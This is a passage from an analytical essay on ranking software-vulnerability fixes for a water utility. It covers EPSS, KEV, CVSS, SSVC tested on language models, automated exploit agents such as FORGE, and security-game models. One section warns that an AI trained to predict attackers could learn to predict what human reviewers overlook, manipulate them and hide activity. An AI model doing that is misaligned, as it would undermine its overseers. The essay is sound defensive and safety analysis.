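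The most troublesome route is feedback on which findings are "interesting". *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a language model sorted security events into "Interesting" and "Not Interesting". If the utility's staff mark findings this way and the searcher learns from their marks, it can't tell whether a reviewer was interested because the loss is large, because a gang in the news used a similar trick, or because the report is well written. It therefore learns about attackers as the staff imagine them, and also about the staff. Asking whether the exploit ran and which listed asset it reached would avoid most of this.

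### Language models answering the SSVC questions

Giving the triage to a language model would save labour, and Al Haddad and colleagues tested how well it works. They asked four inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek to answer the SSVC questions for 384 real vulnerabilities. They used twelve wordings of the request and three imaginary organisations (such as a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and ran each combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. A program then applied the decision tree to each model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with answers published by CISA.

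The F1 score measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The best scores were 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission and well-being. The final decisions were much worse. In the power-plant scenario, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek's model did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. Only Google's was right more often than wrong, with about 22,200 correct decisions and 11,900 that were too urgent.

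These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. The differences between questions are more useful than the total scores. The models did worst on the question that depends on the organisation's own values. CISA's data don't include answers to that question, so the researchers had to score the models against the organisations they had imagined, which may have lowered the scores. Even so, the result gives some support for having people state the values, as the proposed design does.

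The models did best on exploitation, the question that depends most on real attackers. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that this information is well documented and that the models' training data probably included similar material. That is a problem for anyone who wants a language model to rank findings without modeling attackers. Even if the request leaves out the attack history, a model asked only for technical impact might still rate a famous flaw higher because of its training. Asking for each answer separately, as the researchers did, at least lets a reviewer see which answer raised the priority.

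### Which leaks matter for safety

Attacker knowledge could be said to "leak" back into the design in three different situations, but only one of them defeats the purpose of keeping the AI ignorant of minds.

If a ranking program receives an EPSS score and multiplies it by the loss, the result depends on what past attackers wanted. The ranking will therefore be a poor guide if new attackers want something else. But the safety purpose is still met, because the score gives the program nothing it could use to mislead a reviewer or predict an operator, and the searcher never receives the score.

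The division also holds when people reorder the list afterwards. The utility's staff may move billing up because they have heard about a gang of thieves. The finished defence then takes account of how attackers think, even though the AI still doesn't model their minds. SSVC leaves room for such judgement, since CERT/CC expects teams with different appetites for risk to assign different priorities to the same combination of answers.

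Training an AI to predict attackers defeats the purpose of using one that does not model minds. The dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant described, such as manipulation and hidden activity, come from what a system can represent and use. Rewarding an AI for guessing which utility a gang will choose next encourages it to represent the gang's aims, beliefs and reactions to defences. Much of that ability would carry over to predicting what a reviewer will overlook. The danger is greatest if the searcher learns this, because it has already found how to break into the plant.

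The predictor's capability makes a large difference. EPSS comes from a model trained to predict exploitation, and IronMiner is a weighted sum of 26 features. Neither is likely to contain anything like a mind, and both might be acceptable as limited models under Arbital's rule for behaviorist genies. A large general-purpose model trained for the same task would be much harder to approve, because nobody could easily check how it made its predictions.

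Training can turn the two harmless situations into the harmful one. An AI can learn almost nothing about attackers from a single EPSS score. But an AI trained on scores for a collection as large as the 323,839 vulnerabilities that Al Haddad and colleagues drew on could work out a good deal about what attackers choose. Training on staff reorderings would let it learn about the staff as well. The utility can prevent this by using the searcher's findings without training it on the scores or reorderings. The drawback is that the searcher will keep reporting things the staff consider trivial, since it can learn only from mechanical results, such as whether an exploit worked.

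### Ranking by what an automated agent can finish

A ranking could rely less on psychology if it were based on testing whether an automated agent can complete an exploit, and at what cost. The agent's success depends on the system and on the agent's abilities, and does not directly measure whether anyone wants to attack.

FORGE, the system that attacked 603 known vulnerabilities in small applications built for the purpose, shows how this could work. Shaikh used separate agents to gather technical information about each flaw, build the applications, plan the attacks, carry them out and write rules for detecting similar attacks. For its first three steps, the attacking agent can only explore the application. The grader scores each attack from 0 to 3. At level 1 the attack triggers the flaw, and at level 2 the attacker gains something significant, such as stolen data. Attacks on some kinds of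 flaw can't be graded above level 2, because those flaws don't normally allow a complete takeover. An audit of 91 graded attacks fully supported 92.3% of the grades.

FORGE's results had almost no connection with attackers' choices. It succeeded on 68.6% of flaws with an EPSS score below 0.001, 68.0% of those between 0.001 and 0.01, 67.7% of those between 0.01 and 0.1, and 62.5% of those above 0.1. Its success rate varied just as little across CVSS severity bands. A ranking independent of attackers' motives should show this pattern, although the evidence is thin for the highest EPSS band, which contained only about 32 flaws. Shaikh also warns that the flaws came from a single collection and may have been unusually alike.

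The flat results are less useful to someone who has to choose what to fix. FORGE built a working application for 424 of the 603 flaws and triggered the flaw in 409 of them, or 96.5%, so triggering does little to separate the flaws it could test. Of the 194 flaws that FORGE didn't trigger, 179 were ones for which its agent couldn't build a working application. That agent failed on 74% of flaws in software written in Rust and only 6% in PHP. A utility that ranked by success alone would therefore put many Rust flaws at the bottom for a reason unrelated to how dangerous they are.

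How far an attack gets distinguishes flaws better. Only 33 of the 424 reached complete takeover, while 295 stopped at level 2, 81 at level 1 and 15 at level 0. Effort also varied: attacks that only triggered a flaw averaged 16.1 steps, and those that went further averaged 7.8. A utility could test each finding against a copy of its own system, with its real firewalls and logins, and record how far the agent got and how much effort it took.

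FORGE isn't entirely free of attacker knowledge, because it uses databases of known exploits and general language models. Removing the databases would make the measurement stricter, though probably less successful. Shaikh estimates that testing all 48,000-plus flaws published in a year would cost about $72,000, so cost is not the main obstacle.

Even a perfect version would measure only how likely an attack is to work and what it costs. To estimate the chance of an attempt, the utility has to add the cost model's assumption that attackers prefer cheap attacks. In the four-findings example, suppose that people try each attack in inverse proportion to its cost, and that the billing and mail attacks cost the same. If the attack on treatment control costs more than 2.8 times as much as either of these, and the attack on pumping more than 2.2 times as much, billing and mail take the top two places.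 The utility would then reach the same decision as it did with the full set of attempt chances, without knowing what any thief wants.

The assumption fails for a saboteur who will pay any price to poison the water. It would also be hard to apply to the utility's most valuable equipment. Shaikh tested open-source web software and code libraries, left out memory errors in C and C++ programs, and makes no claim about the embedded software in machines such as pumps. The utility could measure the cost of attacking its billing website this way, but would have to compare that figure with an engineer's estimate for the chlorine controls.

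## How much data on real attackers improves triage

In the four-findings example, the water utility could make two repairs, and choosing them with knowledge of how often people try each attack removed about twelve times as much expected loss, but the probabilities were invented. Researchers have measured what attack data adds for real software flaws and found gains ranging from large to none. Their studies compare published scores, not rankings built on an owner's asset values, so they provide only indirect evidence about the proposed design.

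### A method from cancer research

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, used a case-control study to examine whether a flaw's CVSS score shows how likely attackers are to exploit it. Their journal article, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), traces the method to the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. Researchers start with people who have the disease, find similar people without it, and look back at who smoked in each group.

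Here the patients are software flaws and the disease is exploitation. The cases were 1,277 flaws that Symantec's products had caught attackers using. Allodi and Massacci drew comparison groups from three sources:

- the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs and which then held 49,599 flaws
- a public collection of *proof-of-concept* exploits, which demonstrate that an attack is possible, for 8,122 flaws
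- a list of 114 flaws used by more than 90 *exploit kits*, black-market tools that check a website visitor's computer for weaknesses and attack any they find

An exploited flaw might differ from an ordinary one simply because it does more damage. To allow for this, they sampled flaws with the same kinds of impact as the exploited ones, and repeated the sampling 400 times. The 2013 results were:

| Source of the flaws | Exploited, if CVSS score is 6 or more | Exploited, if score is below 6 | Difference |
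|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| Public proof of concept | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 points |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 points |

(The first row doesn't subtract exactly because the figures summarise many samples.)

Allodi and Massacci call the last column the reduction in risk from fixing the higher-scoring flaws. For comparison, they cite a 43% reduction for seat belts. On this measure, patching by CVSS score alone reduces risk very little, while patching high-scoring flaws that appear in exploit kits reduces it by more than 43%.

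The last column shows how informative the CVSS score is within each source. The second column is a better measure of how much it helps to know that a flaw is in an exploit kit. Among flaws with similar scores, attackers had exploited 5% of those in the general database and 82% of those in the kits. The difference is very large, but a kit is itself a tool for attacking people, so finding a flaw in one is close to observing the attack. The kit figures also include only ten low-scoring flaws, two of which attackers had exploited.

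CVSS did particularly badly at ruling flaws out. In the NVD samples, about 92% of exploited flaws scored 6 or more, but so did about 76% of the others. A utility that fixed every flaw scoring 6 or more would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was attacking.

Allodi (2015) compared how well different patching policies performed against real attacks. Policies that used evidence about attackers removed most of the risk with a small fraction of the patching that standard practice required.

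These results, like the work-averse attacker model, apply only to mass attacks, because Symantec's general antivirus products were unlikely to record an attack aimed at one company. Allodi and Massacci also made an exception for nuclear plants, where any proof-of-concept exploit is a problem because even a software crash could cause a national emergency. The same reasoning applies to the utility's chlorine controls.

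### What EPSS learns from

EPSS turns this kind of evidence into a daily forecast. The first version was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). The SANS Internet Storm Center describes the current one as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs from exploit databases, threat intelligence, collections of proof-of-concept code and the NVD. The model learns which combinations of these signals tend to precede attacks. Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that about 12,000 flaws show evidence of exploitation every month.

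The model's builders judge a list of flaws to fix by two measures:

**coverage = exploited flaws on the list ÷ all exploited flaws**

**efficiency = exploited flaws on the list ÷ all flaws on the list**

Suppose the utility's software has 1,000 known flaws and attackers exploit 20 of them. A list of 50 flaws that includes 10 of the 20 has 50% coverage and 20% efficiency. Fixing all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 2%.

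Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, report a large gain from attack data. They marked a flaw as urgent if it had a CVSS score of at least 7 and was either in KEV or had an EPSS score of at least 0.088. They tested the rule on 28,377 flaws, using security companies' reports to establish which ones attackers had exploited. The rule achieved 85.6% coverage, was about 18 times as efficient as using CVSS, and reduced the urgent work by about 95%. However, they took the KEV and EPSS data for all the flaws from a single date, so some scores may already have reflected the attacks they were supposed to predict.

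The first scores from version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well each version ranked exploited flaws above the rest on 4 May 2026, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. The improvement is substantial, but the company doesn't convert it into coverage or efficiency, so a utility can't tell how many more attacks it would catch with a list of a given length.

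### Two lists of the same length

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested prediction more strictly. For each flaw that entered the NVD from 17 March 2025 to 31 March 2026, they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They removed flaws already in KEV because those attacks were already known. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many of those entered KEV in the next 180 days.

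| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random 5% | 2 | 0.6 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

The attack-based forecast caught about three times as many flaws as the severity score in 2025. It did no better in early 2026, but that comparison used only eleven flaws, too few to show much. Both methods beat random selection in both periods, so a severity score that ignores attackers' aims still gives some indication of what they will exploit.

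Both lists were inefficient. In 2025, a team following EPSS would have examined about 120 flaws for each one that later entered KEV, and a team following CVSS would have examined about 384. More than half of the flaws that later entered KEV were on neither list.

Raising the share of flaws examined to 10% helped only a little. EPSS then caught 20 of the 40 flaws from 2025 but still only 3 of the 11 from 2026, while CVSS caught 9 from 2025 and 5 from 2026. For 2025, examining every flaw on either 5% list would have caught 19 by checking 3,570 different flaws, almost the same as EPSS alone at 10%, which caught 20 by checking 3,837. Severity and attack data therefore found partly different flaws, but combining them was not much better than using a longer EPSS list.

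Timing also matters, because a forecast changes as evidence arrives. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study, the flaw CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. It entered KEV about seven weeks later. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because the researchers gave priority to NIST's own rating once it was available, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list.

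These forecasts all came from EPSS version 4. No comparable test of version 5 seems to exist yet, and such a test would need several months of later KEV entries.

### Thousands of flaws with the same score

The result for early 2026 depended heavily on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, so all the flaws share at most 101 different values. In that period, 169 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 589 places on the list for the 1,434 flaws that scored exactly 9.8.

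Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the places in order of publication, and ran out on flaws from 11 February. Four of the tied flaws later entered KEV. Three had appeared early enough to get a place, and the fourth, from 11 March, had not. With one more from above the tie, CVSS caught four. If they had chosen among the tied flaws by lot, the average would have been:

**1 + 589 × (4 ÷ 1,434) = 2.6**

This is slightly below the three that EPSS caught. Random selection would have put CVSS ahead about 19% of the time and EPSS ahead about 46%, with a tie in the remaining 35%. The apparent win for CVSS is therefore not evidence that severity scores had become the better guide.

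The 2025 result is much more robust. In it, 3,743 flaws with a CVSS score of 9.8 tied for 1,678 places, but even the luckiest choice among them would have brought the CVSS total to only 9, short of 16.

These ties are a reason to doubt that the study makes the right comparison for the proposed design. CVSS leaves most of its list tied because its scale is coarse and generic, not because it leaves attackers out. The utility's managers could break many of the ties with their asset values, ranking a 9.8 flaw in treatment control above a 9.8 flaw in staff mail without considering an attacker. The study may therefore understate how well a ranking without attacker data could perform, although a ranking with attacker data could use the asset values too.

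The results also depend on who assigned the score. About 60% of the flaws in each period had a CVSS score from someone other than NIST, such as the software's maker. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, the number of flaws that CVSS caught fell from 5 to 1 for 2025 and from 4 to 0 for 2026.

### Why the scores disagree

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, which predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. When the researchers sorted the scores into categories, agreement between the systems was close to chance, though the CVSS and EPSS rankings had a weak to moderate correlation. A request for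 the top 20 flaws by CVSS would have returned 198, because so many tied with the twentieth.

Some disagreement between the scores is desirable because severity and the chance of an attack are separate factors in the expected-loss formula. If two scores always agreed, one of them would be unnecessary. Koscinski and colleagues similarly note that the scoring systems measure different things. They advise against averaging the scores and recommend interpreting them according to how important each asset is to the organisation.

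They checked the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in KEV. Only 19.9% had reached 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score by then. They conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

However, a threshold of 50% is too demanding. If 1,000 flaws each have a 3% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 30 of them, and the forecasts will have been right even though all 30 had low scores. A flaw with a low score can also rank near the top. CVE-2025-68613 was in the top 5% when its score was only 3.5%. Koscinski and colleagues show that a utility can't wait for an EPSS score above 50% before it acts. The missing scores were a weakness, but a smaller one now, since every eligible flaw in the later study by Martinuz and Ceravolo had an EPSS score after 30 days.

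Of the 13 Microsoft flaws listed in KEV as exploited, CVSS scored 12 at 7 or above. But it also put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three groups, so a high score did little to distinguish the 13 from the rest.

### What the KEV catalogue misses

KEV is a convenient measure of success because it is public and dated, but it records only attacks that somebody noticed and CISA confirmed. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 1,513 flaws in KEV in February 2026. A list from the security company VulnCheck, which includes KEV, had 4,599. Attackers may therefore have exploited some of the selected flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo counted as misses.

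The date in KEV is the date CISA listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. Akhoundali and colleagues note that staff update the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days. If a list included a flaw after the first attacks but before CISA did, it would count as a success, even though it came too late for the first victims.

A more serious problem is that KEV and EPSS may miss the same attacks. Akhoundali and colleagues argue that EPSS's sources over-represent attacks over a network, because attacks that require physical proximity are harder to detect. Someone who plugs a laptop into a pump controller is less likely to leave a public record than someone who attacks a website. If both KEV and EPSS miss such attacks, EPSS will look more accurate than it is at predicting the sabotage that a water utility most fears.

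Recent KEV entries show why defenders still want this information. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that CISA added four flaws on 20 November and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them. Three had a CVSS score of 9.8, so severity alone would not have distinguished them from many similar flaws. The fourth, in business software from SAP, scored only 6.5.

### Attacks now help decide which flaws NIST analyses

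Attack records also affect the severity data. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyse every flaw in the NVD. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST had analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, it could not keep up. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists the three groups that now get priority:

1. flaws in KEV, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day of their listing
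2. flaws in software that the federal government uses
3. flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data or industrial equipment

The other flaws stay in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitting organisation has supplied one.

Only the first criterion fails the change-of-attacker test, as KEV itself does, because the other two concern how important the software is. KEV entries already had priority before April, but the remaining flaws now may never be analyzed. A utility could therefore rank flaws by severity alone, believe it had left attackers out of the ranking, and still rely on data that is more complete where attackers have been active.

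The gaps are already large. VulnCheck estimated that about 10,000 flaws from 2025 still had no CVSS score (The Hacker News, 2026). By 18 November 2026, the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). NIST is looking for a longer-term solution, and in August it asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

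The proposed design depends less on this database than most triage does, because its searcher can test a flaw directly, whether or not NIST has analysed it. This testing makes the missing severity scores less important, but it doesn't supply the missing attack data.

### A fair test

The way the studies so far measure success favours attack data. They count exploited flaws, which EPSS is built to predict, whereas the proposed design is meant to prevent loss. In the water company's first example, an attack on dosing would cost $100 million and one on billing $2 million. A list that stopped one dosing attack would save as much as a list that stopped 50 billing attacks, but the second list would score 50 times higher on a count of exploited flaws.

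The studies also cover only public flaws in widely used software. Attack data might help much less with the many findings on the searcher's list that have no EPSS score.

A fair test would give both sides the same information except for the attack data:

1. Each organisation's managers rate their assets before anyone shows them the findings or the attack data.
2. The same search produces one set of findings for each organisation.
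3. One ranking multiplies each loss by the chance that the attack works. A second also multiplies by the estimated chance of an attempt, using EPSS, KEV and analysts' judgement.
4. Both rankings get the same budget in money or hours of work. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave their lists equal numbers of flaws, but one repair can cost far more than another.
5. Assessors who don't know which ranking an organisation used add up its actual losses from attacks.

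The researchers would have to decide in advance how to break ties, where every score comes from and what date the data is from. A third ranking that used attack data without asset values would show how much the managers' ratings contribute.

Replaying old incidents would be cheaper, but once an organisation repairs a weakness, nobody can observe whether attackers would have used it. Old records therefore contain the least evidence about the weaknesses that defenders already thought important. Randomly assigning organisations to one ranking or the other avoids this problem, since the two groups should face similar attackers.

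Comparing two rankings by random assignment requires many organisations. Suppose 5% of organisations using the first ranking suffer a serious attack each year, and 3% of those using the second. By a standard calculation, a one-year trial would need about 1,500 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial measured only sabotage, and the second ranking cut the yearly rate from 1 in 1,000 organisations to 1 in 2,000, each group would need about 47,000.

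A trial could therefore show whether attack data reduces common losses such as theft from billing systems, but probably not whether it leaves a utility more exposed to a rare disaster. For disasters, researchers could recalculate the losses under different assumed rates of sabotage and report the rate at which a different ranking becomes the better one. The utility's managers would then only have to judge whether the true rate is above or below that figure.

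## Placing limited defences against an attacker who chooses

In the four-findings example, each attack had a fixed chance of being attempted, but attackers respond to defences. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites research showing that terrorists shifted from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. A defender who ignores such shifts may spend resources diverting an attack instead of preventing it.

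*Security games* are mathematical models of this problem. The defender moves first and commits to a pattern of protection, such as posting a guard at one site on 70% of nights and at another on the remaining 30%, in random order. The attacker watches long enough to learn the percentages, then picks a target without knowing where the guard will be that night. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on such models. ARMOR randomised police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigned US air marshals to flights. Their adoption shows that security agencies can use the method, but not that it reduced attacks.

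### One guard and two targets

Suppose the water utility has one night guard for two sites, and the guard stops any attack at the site he is watching. A successful attack costs 10 at the treatment plant (target A) and 4 at the billing office (target B). If the guard covers the plant with probability *c* and the office otherwise, the expected losses are:

**attack on the plant: 10 × (1 − c)**

**attack on the office: 4 × c**

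The *worst-case plan*, or minimax plan, makes the larger of these two expected losses as small as possible. More nights at the plant reduce its expected loss but raise the office's, so the utility does best by making them equal. That happens when *c* is 10/14, or 0.714, and the expected loss is then 2.86 whichever site the attacker chooses. If the guard stayed at the plant every night, an attack on the office would cause a loss of 4. The plan depends only on the managers' stated losses and on what the guard can do, so it passes the change-of-attacker test. Searches for the most damaging attack on a power grid use the same logic.

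The *Stackelberg plan*, named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first, also uses the attacker's values. Suppose a successful attack is worth 2 to a thief at the plant and 6 at the office. The thief then expects to gain 2 × (1 − *c*) from the plant and 6 × *c* from the office, which are equal when *c* is 0.25. If *c* is slightly higher, the thief prefers the office, where the guard is present about three nights out of four, and the utility expects to lose about 1.0. If *c* is slightly lower, the thief prefers the plant, and the utility expects to lose more than 7.5.

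| Plan | Nights at the plant | Expected loss to the thief | Expected loss to an attacker who shares the utility's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 71.4% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Stackelberg, designed for the thief | Just over 25% | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Knowing the thief's values therefore cuts the loss by almost two thirds, but being wrong about the attacker multiplies it by more than seven. If these are the only two possible attackers, the utility should use the Stackelberg plan only if it is more than 71% sure that it faces the thief. No mix of the two plans would do better on average, because the average loss changes linearly from one plan to the other.

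Small errors matter too. If *c* is 0.26, the thief expects 1.56 from the office and 1.48 from the plant. A thief who valued the office at 5.6 instead of 6 would expect only 1.46 from it and choose the plant, raising the utility's expected loss from about 1 to 7.4. The utility could allow a margin by setting *c* at 0.4. Its expected loss would rise to 1.6, but the thief would still choose the office as long as he valued it at more than 1.5 times the plant.

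### When the plans agree

The worst-case and Stackelberg plans are the same in a *zero-sum* game, where the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. In the guard example only the ratio of the attacker's values matters, so an attacker who valued the sites at 5 and 2 would also lead the utility to set *c* at 0.714. The utility therefore has little to gain from studying the values of a saboteur who only wants to hurt it, and more to gain from studying thieves, whose values differ more from its own.

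Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the games behind the deployed systems were not zero-sum. They give an example with one guard and three targets that attract the attacker equally, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 points if the guard is at the target under attack. The worst-case plan covers the targets 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time. A plan that minimises the attacker's best payoff covers each of them a third of the time. (Confusingly, Korzhyk and colleagues call this second plan "minimax" and the worst-case plan "maximin".)

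Their main question was what a defender should do without knowing whether the attacker is watching. If neither side can see the other's choice, the standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing its own plan alone. They proved that a Stackelberg plan is also a Nash equilibrium plan for the defender under two conditions:

- the attacker strikes only one target
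- a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group

The airport patrols meet the second condition. The air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete return trips.

The defender can use the same plan in both cases, but may not get the same result. If the thief in the guard example can't observe the pattern, the equilibrium plan is still to cover the plant a quarter of the time. However, the thief now attacks the plant two times in seven and the office five times in seven, and the utility's expected loss is:

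**(2/7 × 7.5) + (5/7 × 1.0) = 2.86**

The worst-case plan guarantees the same figure without any knowledge of the thief. In this example, knowing the thief's values reduces the loss only if the thief watches the guard and reacts.

The proof also fails if an attacker can strike several targets at once. A visible guard might keep attackers away from a chlorine store even if the guard could do little once an attack began. If attackers can't see the guard, the guard doesn't deter them and may be more useful at another site they will also attack.

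### When the attacker's values are unknown

A utility will rarely know an attacker's values exactly, but it may be able to judge which are likely. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises a model of this situation, which Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) later published in full. The defender assigns a probability to every possible set of attacker values and decides how much to spend on each site. The attacker sees the spending and chooses the site with the highest expected payoff.

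Making one site more secure can increase the defender's expected loss. Suppose attacks on the treatment plant work half the time and the utility can't improve that, while attacks on the billing office work 20% of the time. The thief expects 1.0 from the plant and 1.2 from the office, so he attacks the office, and the utility expects to lose 0.8. If a free software update cut the office's figure to 10%, the thief would expect only 0.6 there. He would attack the plant instead, and the utility's expected loss would rise to 5. A defender who looked only at the worst case would see no difference, because the expected loss from an attack on the plant is 5 with or without the update.

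The best plan can also leave a site completely undefended, even if an attack on it would certainly succeed. This happens when the defender has a limited budget and the sites differ greatly in value. But the result depends on how the defender represents what it doesn't know. According to a later paper also called *Choosing what to protect*, Nikoofal and Zhuang studied a defender who knows only the range in which each of the attacker's values lies, with no probabilities. Their defender leaves no target undefended. Two utilities with the same plant and the same intelligence could therefore protect different sites because only one assigned probabilities to the attacker's values.

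Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, also analysed a defender who is unsure which targets terrorists prefer. Mathews and Lowenberg explain that in this model, extra protection at one site reduces the expected loss there but increases it at the others. In a related game without that uncertainty, Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that the defender does best by minimising the attacker's best payoff, even though the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. The defender needs to know the attacker's values to work out this plan. In the guard example, *c* is 0.25 under this plan and 0.714 under the worst-case plan.

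Mathews and Lowenberg's own model shows how much can depend on those values. If a government knows which of two targets a terrorist values more, it should give that target more security, even if the government values the other one more. If the terrorist's only choice is where to strike, the government should steer the attack to the target it values less, unless that target's value relative to the other is higher for the government than for the terrorist. In the guard example, the office is worth 0.4 times as much as the plant to the utility and three times as much to the thief, so the utility should steer the thief to the office.

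Knowledge of attackers is especially useful when there are many similar targets. Suppose a country has 1,000 small pumping stations, each worth $1 million, and an attacker will destroy one of them this year. Protecting them all at $5,000 each would cost $5 million to prevent a loss of at most $1 million. Bier concludes that a defender should invest only if a fairly small number of targets stand out, and that this makes good intelligence about attackers' goals more valuable. Bier gives the example of a country with a large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Even if an attacker has no preference between the large system and a small one, the chance of an attack on any particular small system is tiny.

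Owners acting separately may not reach this answer. Each station's owner could benefit from a fence that sends the attacker to a neighbour, although the fence does not make the country safer. Bier describes the result as a "security race" in which owners together spend more than a single defender would. A regulator that asked every utility to run the worst-case plan separately might cause the same overspending, because no utility's plan would count its neighbours' losses.

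In the model, a defender also does better if attackers can see the defences, because only visible defences steer them towards less damaging targets. The model excludes hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems, and a visible defence could make a target more attractive to them. However, the border study described earlier found a large benefit from hidden sensors, and Mathews and Lowenberg cite later models in which secrecy is best when each side is unsure of the other's abilities.

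### Predicting choices as well as values

A defender who knows exactly what an attacker values may still be unable to predict the attacker's choice. When *c* is just above 0.25, the thief can take almost a 75% chance of gaining 2 at the plant or slightly more than a 25% chance of gaining 6 at the office. The office has the higher average gain, but a thief who dislikes risk may prefer the plant, where the utility would lose about 7.5 on average. Qian, Haskell and Tambe note in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that attackers in earlier security games were assumed to care only about the average, although extensive research has found that attackers in some settings, such as terrorist groups, are averse to risk.

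*Quantal response* models allow for imperfect choices. They assume that people usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The chance of attacking a target is:

**chance = e^(λ × target's expected value) ÷ sum of the same expression for all targets**

If λ is zero, people choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best target. Researchers estimated λ at 0.76 from earlier experiments. At that level, an extra point of expected value makes people about 2.1 times as likely to choose a target. A method called BRQR uses this model to find the defender's best plan.

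Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that doesn't model how people make decisions. It assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best target, but limits the damage if the attacker chooses another. The defender's extra loss can be no more than β times what the attacker gives up by choosing badly. In the guard example, this leads to:

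**c = (10 + 2β) ÷ (14 + 8β)**

| β | Nights at the plant | Expected loss if the thief picks the office | Expected loss if the thief picks the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 2.18 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 37.0% | 1.48 | 6.30 |
| Very large | 25% | 1.00 | 7.50 |

Setting β to zero gives the worst-case plan, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg plan. At any β above zero, MATCH uses the attacker's values, so it fails the change-of-attacker test. It leaves out only the psychology of how attackers choose.

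Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in an online game based on Los Angeles airport. Three guards protected eight gates, and each participant chose one gate to attack. Participants could see the rewards and penalties for both sides and the chance that a guard would be at each gate. They could earn 15 cents for every point they won. The study had 363 participants, who played 8,823 games.

MATCH left the defender significantly better off in 42 of 100 new settings and BRQR in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. Pita and colleagues had set β to 1 without fitting it to any data. BRQR probably did badly because it predicted people's choices poorly. In 83 of the 100 settings, a statistical test rejected its forecast of how often participants would choose each gate.

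The researchers then retested BRQR, estimating λ separately for 15 of the settings. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39, where an extra point makes a gate about four times as likely to be chosen. MATCH was still significantly better in 8 of the 15, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. This was a hard test for BRQR because all 15 came from settings where MATCH had already done better. The wide range of estimates suggests more generally that a parameter estimated from one set of targets may not apply to another.

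### A better model of the attacker

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result with a different model of how people choose. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Instead of calculating each target's expected value, the model gives it a score that simply adds up the things a participant can see:

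**score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty**

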